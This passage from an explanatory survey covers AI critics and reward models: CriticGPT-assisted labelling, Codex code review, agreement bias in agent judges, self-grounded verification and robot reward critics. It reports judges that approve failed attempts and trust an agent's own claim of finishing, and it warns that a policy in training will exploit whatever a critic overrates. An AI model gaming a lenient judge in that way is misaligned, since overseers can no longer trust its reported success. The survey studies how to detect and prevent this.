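| Comparison, on natural bugs | Preference rate | 69% confidence interval |
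|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |
| A person with CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |

A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide, but all three rates would still be above 50%. The natural bugs in this test are bugs in ChatGPT's code that a rater had already found and described. The set therefore leaves out the bugs that raters overlook, which are the ones a critic most needs to find.

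#### What the person adds

To test how people and CriticGPT work together, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those written by unassisted people and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those written by unassisted people.

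The person therefore mainly improves precision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, summarises the result as the team failing to outperform the model alone. That is fair for comprehensiveness, but no setting of the FSBS search gave CriticGPT alone the combination of comprehensiveness and few false claims that the team achieved by deleting bad comments.

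#### Answers that a rater had called flawless

In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT without FSBS on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of the answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

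The 24% counts only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently covers all answers rated flawless. The difference therefore comes partly from the critic selecting suspicious answers and only partly from its helping people see the fault. Contractors who believed an invented problem would also add to the 24%, and there was no planted flaw to check their ratings against. The result does suggest that the critic's skill extends beyond code, but about three quarters of its warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating, and someone had to read each one.

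#### A direct test of the labels

Finding more bugs matters for training only if it leads to better labels. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improve labels, using difficult programming problems with a test suite that determines which solutions are correct. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, each with a critique. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

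The likely reason is that the researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people, but the critic had only one attempt at each. The test also used an early critic without FSBS. Still, RLHF raters choose the better of two answers, so this negative result is more relevant to training than the count of planted bugs.

### What the 2024 experiments leave open

The code in these tests is short enough to fit in a single answer, with no other files to consult, and each fault can usually be found in one passage. Real bugs can depend on many lines in several places, but McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs of that kind.

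The rate of invented bugs also remains high in absolute terms, and OpenAI reports that raters sometimes mislabel answers after reading about one. Invented bugs can be difficult to recognise. The paper shows CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program, including one about the name of an imported library and one about an authentication tag that the program discards. OpenAI states in the caption that at least one comment is a hallucination, but does not identify which. A rater would need to know the library well to decide.

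Critiques could also introduce consistent new biases. If a critic complains about missing error handling in every program, raters may start marking down any answer without it, and ChatGPT would learn to add error handling everywhere. Adding more raters would not remove this bias if they all read the same complaint. Raters also differ in how readily they correct a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels an AI had already filled in. Those with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes.

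Above all, McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted labels. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, and say that testing this would be expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence on whether assisted labels improve the reward model. Labels from annotators who used search engines and strong language models raised a reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when annotators had only model-written notes on what mattered in each comparison. But the search engines may account for part of the difference, and a better reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

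### From rating aid to code reviewer

Maja Trębacz, who devised FSBS, later worked on a critic for software developers that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the critic in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

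The main technical difference is that CriticGPT received a question and an answer, while the new reviewer can read all the files in a project's repository and run the code and its tests. When the team gave GPT-5 this access instead of only the changed lines, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. Running code is especially useful for precision because the reviewer can test a suspected problem before reporting it.

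#### Why precision comes first

The reader of the comments has also changed. A developer can switch off a reviewer that wastes time, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the problem would have cost only six minutes, the chance has to be about 94%. A reviewer should therefore report a suspected serious bug on fairly weak evidence, but stay silent about a minor one unless it is almost certain.

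In training, the priorities are reversed. Trębacz and colleagues say that a check used as a reward for a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible and can be oversensitive. It can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real projects doesn't have. They therefore treat reviewing code for developers and providing a training reward as separate tasks. This settles the balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms for developers, but CriticGPT's raters fall between the two cases because they produce training labels and also have limited time to check each comment.

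#### How developers use it

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on its comments were positive.

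These figures measure usefulness better than a rating form can, but they do not measure accuracy. Code authors often let Codex make the suggested change, perhaps without checking whether the comment was right, and they may also ignore a correct comment. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Even experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. In 2024, planted bugs had made comments easier to assess, but ordinary pull requests have no known bugs to check them against.

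An independent benchmark gives an idea of what AI reviewers miss when they emphasise precision. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned people's comments on 184 pull requests into 234 automated tests. Each AI reviewer commented on the original code, and a coding agent revised the code using only those comments. A passed test means that the reviewer's comments led the agent to fix a problem that a person had raised.

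| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |

Codex covered the fewest human concerns overall, but on tests that run the code it did as well as Claude Code with a quarter of the comments. It did worse on tests that look for a particular change in the program's text, such as a different type of data field. This suggests that commenting less does little harm when the concern is how the program behaves, although only 42 tests ran the code.

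None of these percentages fully measures recall, because they leave out real problems that an automated reviewer found but the human reviewers missed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people examined 92 comments from the four tools and judged 84% of them useful.

#### Whether a person still decides

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human reviewers. OpenAI still offers the tool, and its *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* now describes a separate security review and rules that each project can write for its own reviews.

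Many projects do not follow the recommendation. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviewing of the rest. In the dataset of *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the same AI product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of the 248,641 pull requests. Codex also uses the same underlying model to write and review code. These cases lack the person who was supposed to delete the false comments and notice the missing ones.

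### Choosing which cases a person should judge

If people cannot check everything, they can concentrate on the cases where the critic is unsure. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, which raters classified as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers measured the fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

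On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for human raters. Giving just those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker collected.

Showing raters more of the fact-checker's output did not help further. Its reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the verdict was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. With only the evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. CriticGPT's comments assert that there is a fault, so they are closer to a verdict than to evidence. An input that makes the program crash would be safer to show raters, because they could run it themselves.

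As raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Showing them the full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence still improved the overall result.

#### PrefVLM

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of labour for simulated robots. Its method, PrefVLM, starts with LIV, the image-scoring model that was a weak baseline for robot CriticGPT. LIV scores every frame of two clips, and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred.

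The software then compares each label with the prediction of the reward model that is learning from these labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss for the pair, −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. It is 0.1 if P is 0.9, about 1.2 if P is 0.3, and 6.9 if P is 0.001. Two thresholds sort the labels:

- If disagreement is low, the software keeps the label.
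- If disagreement is very high, it assumes that LIV was wrong and reverses the label.
- If disagreement is in between, the pair counts as uncertain, and a person labels a random sample of such pairs.

The human labels train the reward model and also adapt LIV through two small added layers. The adapted model also learns to infer which action the robot took between two successive images. Without this additional training, success rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the behaviour that people had labelled.

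On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched or exceeded PEBBLE with 2,000. PEBBLE is a 2021 method that uses only human labels. When Ghosh and colleagues started from a LIV model already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one, 500 labels were enough, not counting those used for the earlier task. Asking people about uncertain pairs also worked better than asking about random ones.

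Contractors in the 2017 experiments on human preferences took three to five seconds per comparison, so saving 1,000 labels saves about an hour of work per task. OpenAI's contractors took 50 minutes to critique a piece of code. If each judgement took that long, the same saving would be more than 800 hours, but nobody has shown that the method also works for code.

The sorting rule can miss the critic's errors when they are consistent. If LIV always ranks a near miss above a real success, the reward model can learn the same ranking. Disagreement is then low, so the software keeps the wrong labels and no person sees those pairs. When Ghosh and colleagues tried the sorting rule on LIV's labels without any human input, it failed to produce good policies. They concluded that the filter had amplified the errors in the labels.

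## Errors critics make and how to find them before training

PrefVLM's filter could not catch errors that its critic made consistently, because nothing else in the system contradicted them. Developers can find such errors by testing the critic on attempts whose outcomes they already know. A single accuracy figure from such a test is not enough, because it counts accepting a failed attempt (a false positive) the same as rejecting a successful one (a false negative).

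Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that false positives damage an agent's training more than false negatives do. Agents that learned from the rewards of vision-language models often did worse than agents that received only a bonus for exploring. A false negative withholds the reward from a good attempt, which the policy may repeat later, but a false positive reinforces a failure. Critics of code can be too harsh and invent bugs, but critics that watch agents are mostly too lenient.

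### Agreement bias

One agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind from an online shop. It searched for the product, clicked the first result and added it to the cart, without comparing prices or checking out. A vision-language critic called the attempt a success and wrote a justification for it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency to approve whatever an agent did "agreement bias". In a more extreme case, the critic accepted an answer that nothing on the agent's screens supported.

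They measured the bias on about 1,300 trajectories. Most came from VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on these tasks 47% of the time. The rest came from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, where the agent UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 22% of the time. The team corrected errors in the web scripts, then determined the ground truth using scripts that can inspect the website or computer directly.

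The critics came from more than 13 model families, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Each critic received the screenshots and actions from an attempt and labelled it a success, partial success or failure. Only full success counted as acceptance. Depending on the model, critics accepted 80% to 96% of the successful attempts but rejected only 34% to 78% of the failed ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 71% of the OSWorld attempts correctly. It accepted 97% of the successes, but also 37% of the failures. Since 78% of the attempts had failed, a critic that rejected every attempt would have been right more often.

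The effect on training labels depends on how often the agent succeeds. The precision of the critic's acceptances, meaning the share that are real successes, is

precision = *a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the agent's success rate, *a* the share of successes that the critic accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. With *s* = 0.22, *a* = 0.97 and *f* = 0.37, precision is 0.43, so most of the attempts that Gemini labelled as successes had failed. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the same critic's precision would be 0.12. A lenient critic therefore gives its worst labels to a policy that has barely begun to learn.

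Averages that combine easy and hard failures are also misleading. In OSWorld runs of up to ten steps, three of the critics rejected an average of 41% of the failures. In runs of more than 30 steps, they rejected 89%, largely because an agent that runs that long has often visibly strayed from the task, for example by repeatedly opening unrelated programs. These long runs made up 42% of the set, which raised the overall rejection rate.

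#### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helped somewhat. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of failed attempts that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected from 47% to 55% on web tasks and from 63% to 73% on desktop tasks. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, improved by only two percentage points over both sets. GPT-5 did best, but with reasoning it still accepted 22% of the failures. Andrade and colleagues found that critics often used their reasoning to explain away the agent's mistakes.

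Taking the majority verdict of eight answers made almost no difference. Voting removes random errors, but a single sampled answer about a failed web attempt was right only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong. The bias towards approval also persisted across 28 scoring formats. Offering only "success" and "failure" made the bias worse, because the critic could no longer label doubtful attempts as partial successes.

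Andrade and colleagues suspect that RLHF is part of the cause, since it can teach a model to satisfy human raters rather than to be accurate, but they did not test this.

Newer models have the same bias towards accepting failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 critics on 1,019 attempts at web, phone, Ubuntu and Windows tasks. Three people labelled every attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The critics accepted failures far more often than they rejected successes, especially when the agent announced that it had finished. On 284 hard attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about, the best critic was right less than 70% of the time and the average critic was right 52% of the time.

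Sun and colleagues report that critics rely more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. Hiding that account probably won't fully fix this, because Andrade and colleagues left the agents' text out of the critics' input and still found the bias. The strongest recent models may be less lenient, at least on robot videos, where GPT-6 Astra accepted few failed actions.

### Describing success before judging

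Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias with a method they call self-grounded verification, which uses the same model twice:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but none of the agent's actions. It describes how one would normally carry out such a task. For the cheapest product, the description might include sorting the results by price and completing the checkout.
2. In a separate request, the model receives this description together with the task and the full trajectory. It then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

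The description and the verdict must come from separate requests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in one response, it rejected 49% of the failed web attempts, hardly more than the original 47%. Splitting the work into two requests with the same wording raised this to 67%, and a prompt written for the first step raised it to 71%. A model that already has the trajectory tends to describe the task to fit what the agent did.

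The quality of the description seems to matter less. Descriptions from a weaker Gemini model gave 69%, while letting the critic search the web without the first step gave 44%. Combining descriptions from three model families worked best, at 76%.

The table gives results for the web and desktop attempts together, in per cent.

| Critic | Failures rejected, usual method | Failures rejected, two steps | Successes accepted, usual method | Successes accepted, two steps |
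|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34 | 51 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44 | 54 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 64 | 78 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

Every critic improved, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode did better than the usual method with reasoning. But the weaker critics still accepted about half of the failures, and all of them rejected slightly more successes than before.

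Some of those extra rejections are defensible. If an agent buys the first product in the list and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script counts a success, but the two-step critic rejects the attempt because the agent never checked the price. The critic's label may be more useful for training, since a policy that learns to click the first result will usually buy the wrong product. Other rejections were clearly wrong. One task allowed an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the critic required the cheapest option across both states. The agent had been right at first but ran out of steps trying to meet that requirement.

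Most of the remaining false positives occur because the critic fails to see something. In one case, both the agent and the critic miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the critic noticed that the agent had stopped too early but missed that the agent had also miscounted some red keys and put a comment in the wrong place. A good task description does not help if the critic can't tell which small button the agent clicked.

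Andrade and colleagues also let the critic supervise agents while they worked. On the web tasks, the agent's success rate was 45% alone, 46% with the usual critic and 54% with the two-step one. The robotics test was a simulated task from the robomimic benchmark, in which an arm inserts an L-shaped piece into a base and hangs a tool on it. The two-step critic first predicts how the scene should look now, then compares its prediction with the camera image. If the two disagree, the policy plans again. The policy completed both parts of the task in 24% of runs alone, 16% with the usual critic and 32% with the two-step critic. Those are 12, 8 and 16 successes out of 50 runs each, so chance could explain much of the difference.

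### Errors of order, length and detail

Critics that compare two attempts can also go wrong because of how the pair is presented. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) provides tests for this that need no human labels. The software damages a copy of a good answer or trajectory in a known way, then shows the judge both versions in each order. The judge should always pick the undamaged version.

KC defines nine kinds of damage for agents that call software tools. In one example task, the agent has to find the current weather in Paris. The correct trajectory calls a weather tool with the city and the units, and the tool returns 15 degrees.

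| Damage to the correct trajectory | What a judge that prefers it has overlooked or rewarded |
|---|---|
| Alter a value passed to the tool, such as the city | A wrong detail in an otherwise normal step |
| Remove a required value | An incomplete request |
| Add a meaningless extra value | An invalid request |
| Replace the tool with another one from the same task | The wrong action |
| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | An invented action |
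| Remove a step before the last | A gap in the work |
| Change the result that the tool returned | False evidence |
| Cut the trajectory off halfway | Unfinished work |
| Repeat steps at the end | Length without any benefit |

KC reports no scores for these trajectory tests. Its measured results are for written answers and a single small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Ten reference answers per language were damaged in five ways, by cutting the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences. Using two strengths of each kind of damage gave 100 pairs, or 200 verdicts, per language.

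| Language | Correct verdicts | Pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Padded answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

In English, the judge changed its verdict on 37 of the 100 pairs when the order of the answers changed. The average understates this effect because the judge favoured the first position in some pairs and the second in others, which mostly cancelled out. As a result, the good answer won only seven percentage points more often when it came first.

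If the judge never declared a tie, it chose the damaged answer in both orders for 5 Arabic pairs, 8 Swahili pairs and no English or Hindi pairs. Discarding every pair whose verdict reversed when the answers were swapped would then have left 63 English labels, all correct, and 48 Swahili labels, 8 of them wrong. Swapping exposes unstable verdicts, but a critic that always overlooks the same fault gives the same wrong answer in both orders. Only testing it on answers with a known fault can reveal that error.

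The samples are small. The padding figures rest on 40 verdicts per language, with 3 errors in English and 10 in Hindi. KC also chose obvious kinds of damage to make sure the altered version was worse, so subtle faults remain untested. For trajectories, someone should still check that the damage matters, since an agent can sometimes skip a step and finish the task properly.

The same idea works for robot video. RoboReward shortened videos of successful attempts and Robometer rewound them, although both teams used the damaged videos mainly for training. A critic tuned on rewound videos should be tested on a different kind of damage, because it may have learned to recognise the rewinding.

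### Accepting only confident successes

Developers can make some critics stricter without further tuning because those critics output a usable measure of confidence. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot arm that learns partly from imagined attempts. A video model predicts what the cameras would show as the arm's policy acts, a critic picks out the predicted attempts that it judges successful, and the policy learns to imitate them.

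The critic is a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 vision-language model that the team tuned on real attempts. It receives 16 frames and a question asking whether the robot completed the instruction. Its direct yes-or-no answers were too lenient. Guo and colleagues therefore read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and accepted an attempt only if this exceeded 0.8. They compared both methods on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

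| True outcome | Direct answer: accepted | Direct answer: rejected | Threshold of 0.8: accepted | Threshold of 0.8: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

Accuracy hardly changed, with 26 correct verdicts instead of 25. But the critic accepted only 11% of failures, down from 44%, and the precision of its acceptances rose from 65% to 83%. It also accepted fewer of the real successes, 45% instead of 68%.

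That tradeoff suits this system because the video model generates 500 attempts per task, so discarding a good one matters little. It would be harder to justify if every attempt took time on a real robot.

The test included only 18 failures, so its estimate of the false-positive rate is imprecise. For 2 out of 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 33%. A stricter threshold can't raise the rate, since it can only turn acceptances into rejections. But of the 11 acceptances it removed, 6 were failures and 5 were successes, so within that group the critic's confidence was a poor guide to the outcome. The policy's average success rate over five real tasks rose from 46% to 87% in two rounds of training, but Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold for comparison.

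A confidence threshold is useful only if confidence differs between good and bad attempts. When Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini to write a confidence score, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale. They tried Platt scaling, a standard method that uses labelled examples to convert scores into probabilities, but the share of failures rejected rose only from 37% to 40%.

It worked better to measure confidence by how often eight sampled answers agreed. After Platt scaling on 605 labelled trajectories, the critic rejected 68% of failures and accepted 77% of successes. Self-grounded verification rejected 71% of failures and accepted 84% of successes, using no labelled examples and only one verdict per attempt.

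### A checking procedure

Developers can combine these tests into a routine and run it before training a reward model on any of the critic's labels. The routine requires a few hundred attempts that were not used to tune the critic or to choose its prompt and threshold.

1. Swap the order of each pair. Count how many verdicts change, not just how often the critic prefers one position. Treat the pairs that change as ties or send them to a person. This step doesn't apply to critics that judge one attempt at a time.

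2. Use known failures. These can be real failures that a person or sensor has confirmed, successful attempts with deliberate damage, and successes paired with the wrong instruction. Check the labels too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 attempts that human annotators had marked as successful and found that 8 had failed. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a screenshot from a phone. Scripts make mistakes as well. Before Andrade and colleagues corrected them, VisualWebArena's scripts recognised only 58% of the successes that people had identified.

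3. Test close pairs separately. Robot CriticGPT did far worse on these than on ordinary pairs, and a combined figure would mostly reflect how many of each the test contained. For critics that judge single attempts, the equivalent is a set of near misses or of attempts on which annotators disagreed.

4. Count false positives and false negatives apart. *CUA-Universe* offers a practical model for this. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge that filters training data for agents in 16 computer applications. For each application, three people reviewed 30 attempts that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were complete successes and the other 5 partial ones. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 25 (5.2%) were complete successes. That figure is not the share of successes lost, which depends on how many attempts the judge rejects.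 If it accepts half of all attempts, it loses about 5% of the successes. If it accepts a tenth, it loses about a third.

5. Repeat the test on trajectories from the policy now in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 63% of the failed web attempts by agents that succeeded about a third of the time, but only 47% of those by an agent that succeeded 47% of the time. A better agent's failures look more like successes, so a test from the start of training can make the critic seem more reliable than it now is. The new sample should include the attempts with the highest rewards, because a policy in training will seek out whatever the critic overrates.

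## Whether a more accurate critic trains a better agent

Testing a critic on a few hundred attempts whose correctness is known takes hours, while training a policy on its labels can take days, so developers would like to use the test to predict how training will turn out. In studies that measured both, the test usually predicted the training result when the critics differed a lot in accuracy and the test resembled the training task. The test is much less reliable for choosing between two good critics that make different kinds of error.

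### Reward accuracy and robot policies in simulation

Before building the RoboReward dataset, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments in robomimic, where a simulated robot arm lifts and places objects. They used reinforcement learning to improve a policy trained on demonstrations.

One experiment compared three kinds of reward from Qwen2.5-VL, which was tuned to watch a whole attempt and output either a success-or-failure verdict, a progress value between 0 and 1, or a progress score from 1 to 5. On three tasks, with three runs each, policies trained on either form of progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on the critic's success-or-failure verdicts did much worse.

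True success labels worked well, so the problem was the learned version of those labels. A likely reason is that a small misjudgement distorts the reward less on a finer scale. If a critic gives a completed attempt 4 instead of 5, the attempt still gets a higher reward than a failure scored 2. If a critic that can only choose between success and failure makes the same slight mistake, the completed attempt gets no reward.

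Lee and colleagues' other experiment measured the effect of accuracy. They saved the critic at several stages of its tuning and measured each version's mean absolute error on held-out attempts. They then trained policies with each version, and with the untuned model, until learning levelled off. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variance in performance.

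This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but all the critics were versions of one model, and a partly tuned critic probably makes more errors of every kind than the finished one. The experiment doesn't show whether two critics with the same average error but different mistakes would train equally good agents.

### Scores on real robot videos

To compare critics on real robots, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench from the human-checked part of their dataset, with 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. They tested 22 models on it, including their own two critics. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) added newer general models and Flora-Rewarder, a critic that NVIDIA tuned for labelling robot data. The benchmark measures each critic's error, so lower scores are better.

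| Critic | Score published | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | October 2026 | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 0.554 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | January 2026 | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | October 2026 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5 mini | January 2026 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 | 0.833 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion weights | January 2026 | 0.845 |
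| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | January 2026 | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 0.887 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | January 2026 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | January 2026 | 1.607 |

In January, the larger RoboReward model ranked first of 22. By October, GPT-6 Astra had passed it without any tuning for robots. But newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.2 did worse than the older, smaller GPT-5 mini.

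GPT-5 mini may have scored well partly because it helped make the dataset. On the RoboArena episodes, which people scored, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of an untuned Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters.

The overall error of 0.665 also averages over large differences between robots. Lee and colleagues averaged the errors of 23 source datasets, so 19 videos of a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as 1,000 RoboArena episodes. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.100 on one pick-and-place dataset and 1.394 on a dataset of two arms handling a towel, so a developer with a two-armed robot would learn little from the overall figure.

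### Training a real robot on the critics' scores

Lee and colleagues then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. They compared three sources of reward: a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, the larger RoboReward critic, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots. Neither critic had seen the tasks before, and each gave one score from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

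| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate critic trained the better policy on both tasks. But the comparison covers only two critics and two tasks, and 20 trials give imprecise success rates. On the monkey task, the human reward led to 15 successes and RoboReward to 10. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. On the drawer task, the human reward and RoboReward differed by only two trials. RoboReward's lead over Gemini, eight trials on one task and seven on the other, is harder to attribute to chance. The trials also don't measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

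Some of Gemini's errors help explain its poor results. In one attempt, the gripper slid off to the right of the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled. In another attempt, the drawer opened and Gemini gave a 2. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel. If it did so regularly, a policy could get full marks without releasing the monkey. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the Gemini-trained policy learned to do this, but its success rate barely rose.

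A developer choosing a critic for this arm could also have compared errors on the benchmark's WidowX videos. RoboReward's error was 0.770 and Gemini's was 1.000, which agrees with the training results. GPT-5 mini's was lower, at 0.530, but Lee and colleagues did not train a policy with it. The comparison is out of date as a guide to which model to use, because Google DeepMind (2026) released a successor to the Gemini model, Robotics-ER 1.6, in April.

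### Different tests favour different critics

On RoboRewardBench, the larger RoboReward critic had 21% less error than the smaller one, but the smaller one did slightly better in *Robometer*'s ranking test on unseen scenes. Of the two best critics of October 2026, Flora-Rewarder has the lower error on RoboRewardBench, but GPT-6 Astra does better in the same ranking test, with a coefficient of 0.82 against Flora-Rewarder's 0.72.

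Leng and colleagues also tested whether critics could find the moments when a robot fails, using 40 episodes with two-armed robots that people had labelled in half-second steps. Flora-Rewarder found 53% of the failure steps but also marked about 11% of the normal steps as failures. GPT-6 Astra found none of the failure steps. Leng and colleagues compared the critics' labels, not policies trained on them, so it is unclear which of these tests a developer should trust.

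*Robometer* has some evidence on whether a more accurate critic trains a better agent. Liang and colleagues trained versions of their critic on simulated tasks from LIBERO, then used the versions as rewards for two new tasks, with five runs each. To compare learning speed, they chose tasks that a policy eventually masters even when rewarded only for success. The policy learned faster with the full critic, which had trained on both comparisons and failures, than with versions that lacked one or both. It also needed between a quarter and half as many attempts with the full critic as with the success-only reward.

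A common test of robot critics, which measures whether a critic's scores rise steadily during successful videos, would have predicted little of this. The version that learned only to predict progress reached a correlation of 0.96 and the full critic 0.98, although the full critic was far better at ranking successes above failures. A critic can give rising scores to any video in which the robot moves purposefully, so a test without failures is a poor measure of the errors that matter most in training.

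The timing of a reward also affects learning. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) compared the larger RoboReward critic with several other rewards in a simulated task of opening a microwave. RoboReward trained a better policy than a reward for success alone, but a worse one than every method that gave a reward at each step. RoboReward scores an attempt once, at the end, so even an accurate score doesn't identify which movements helped.

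Results on simple tasks may not carry over to delicate ones. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more data on bad robot behaviour, measured how often robot critics put two attempts in the order that people preferred. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The critics scored in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning an object, and between 52% and 62% for using tools. They still gave these attempts high scores, which the paper attributes to critics rewarding signs of progress and giving too little weight to poor execution. The real-robot results above may be a favourable case, because pulling a drawer open depends less on how carefully the robot moves.

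### Web agents: judges that accept too much and rules that reject too much

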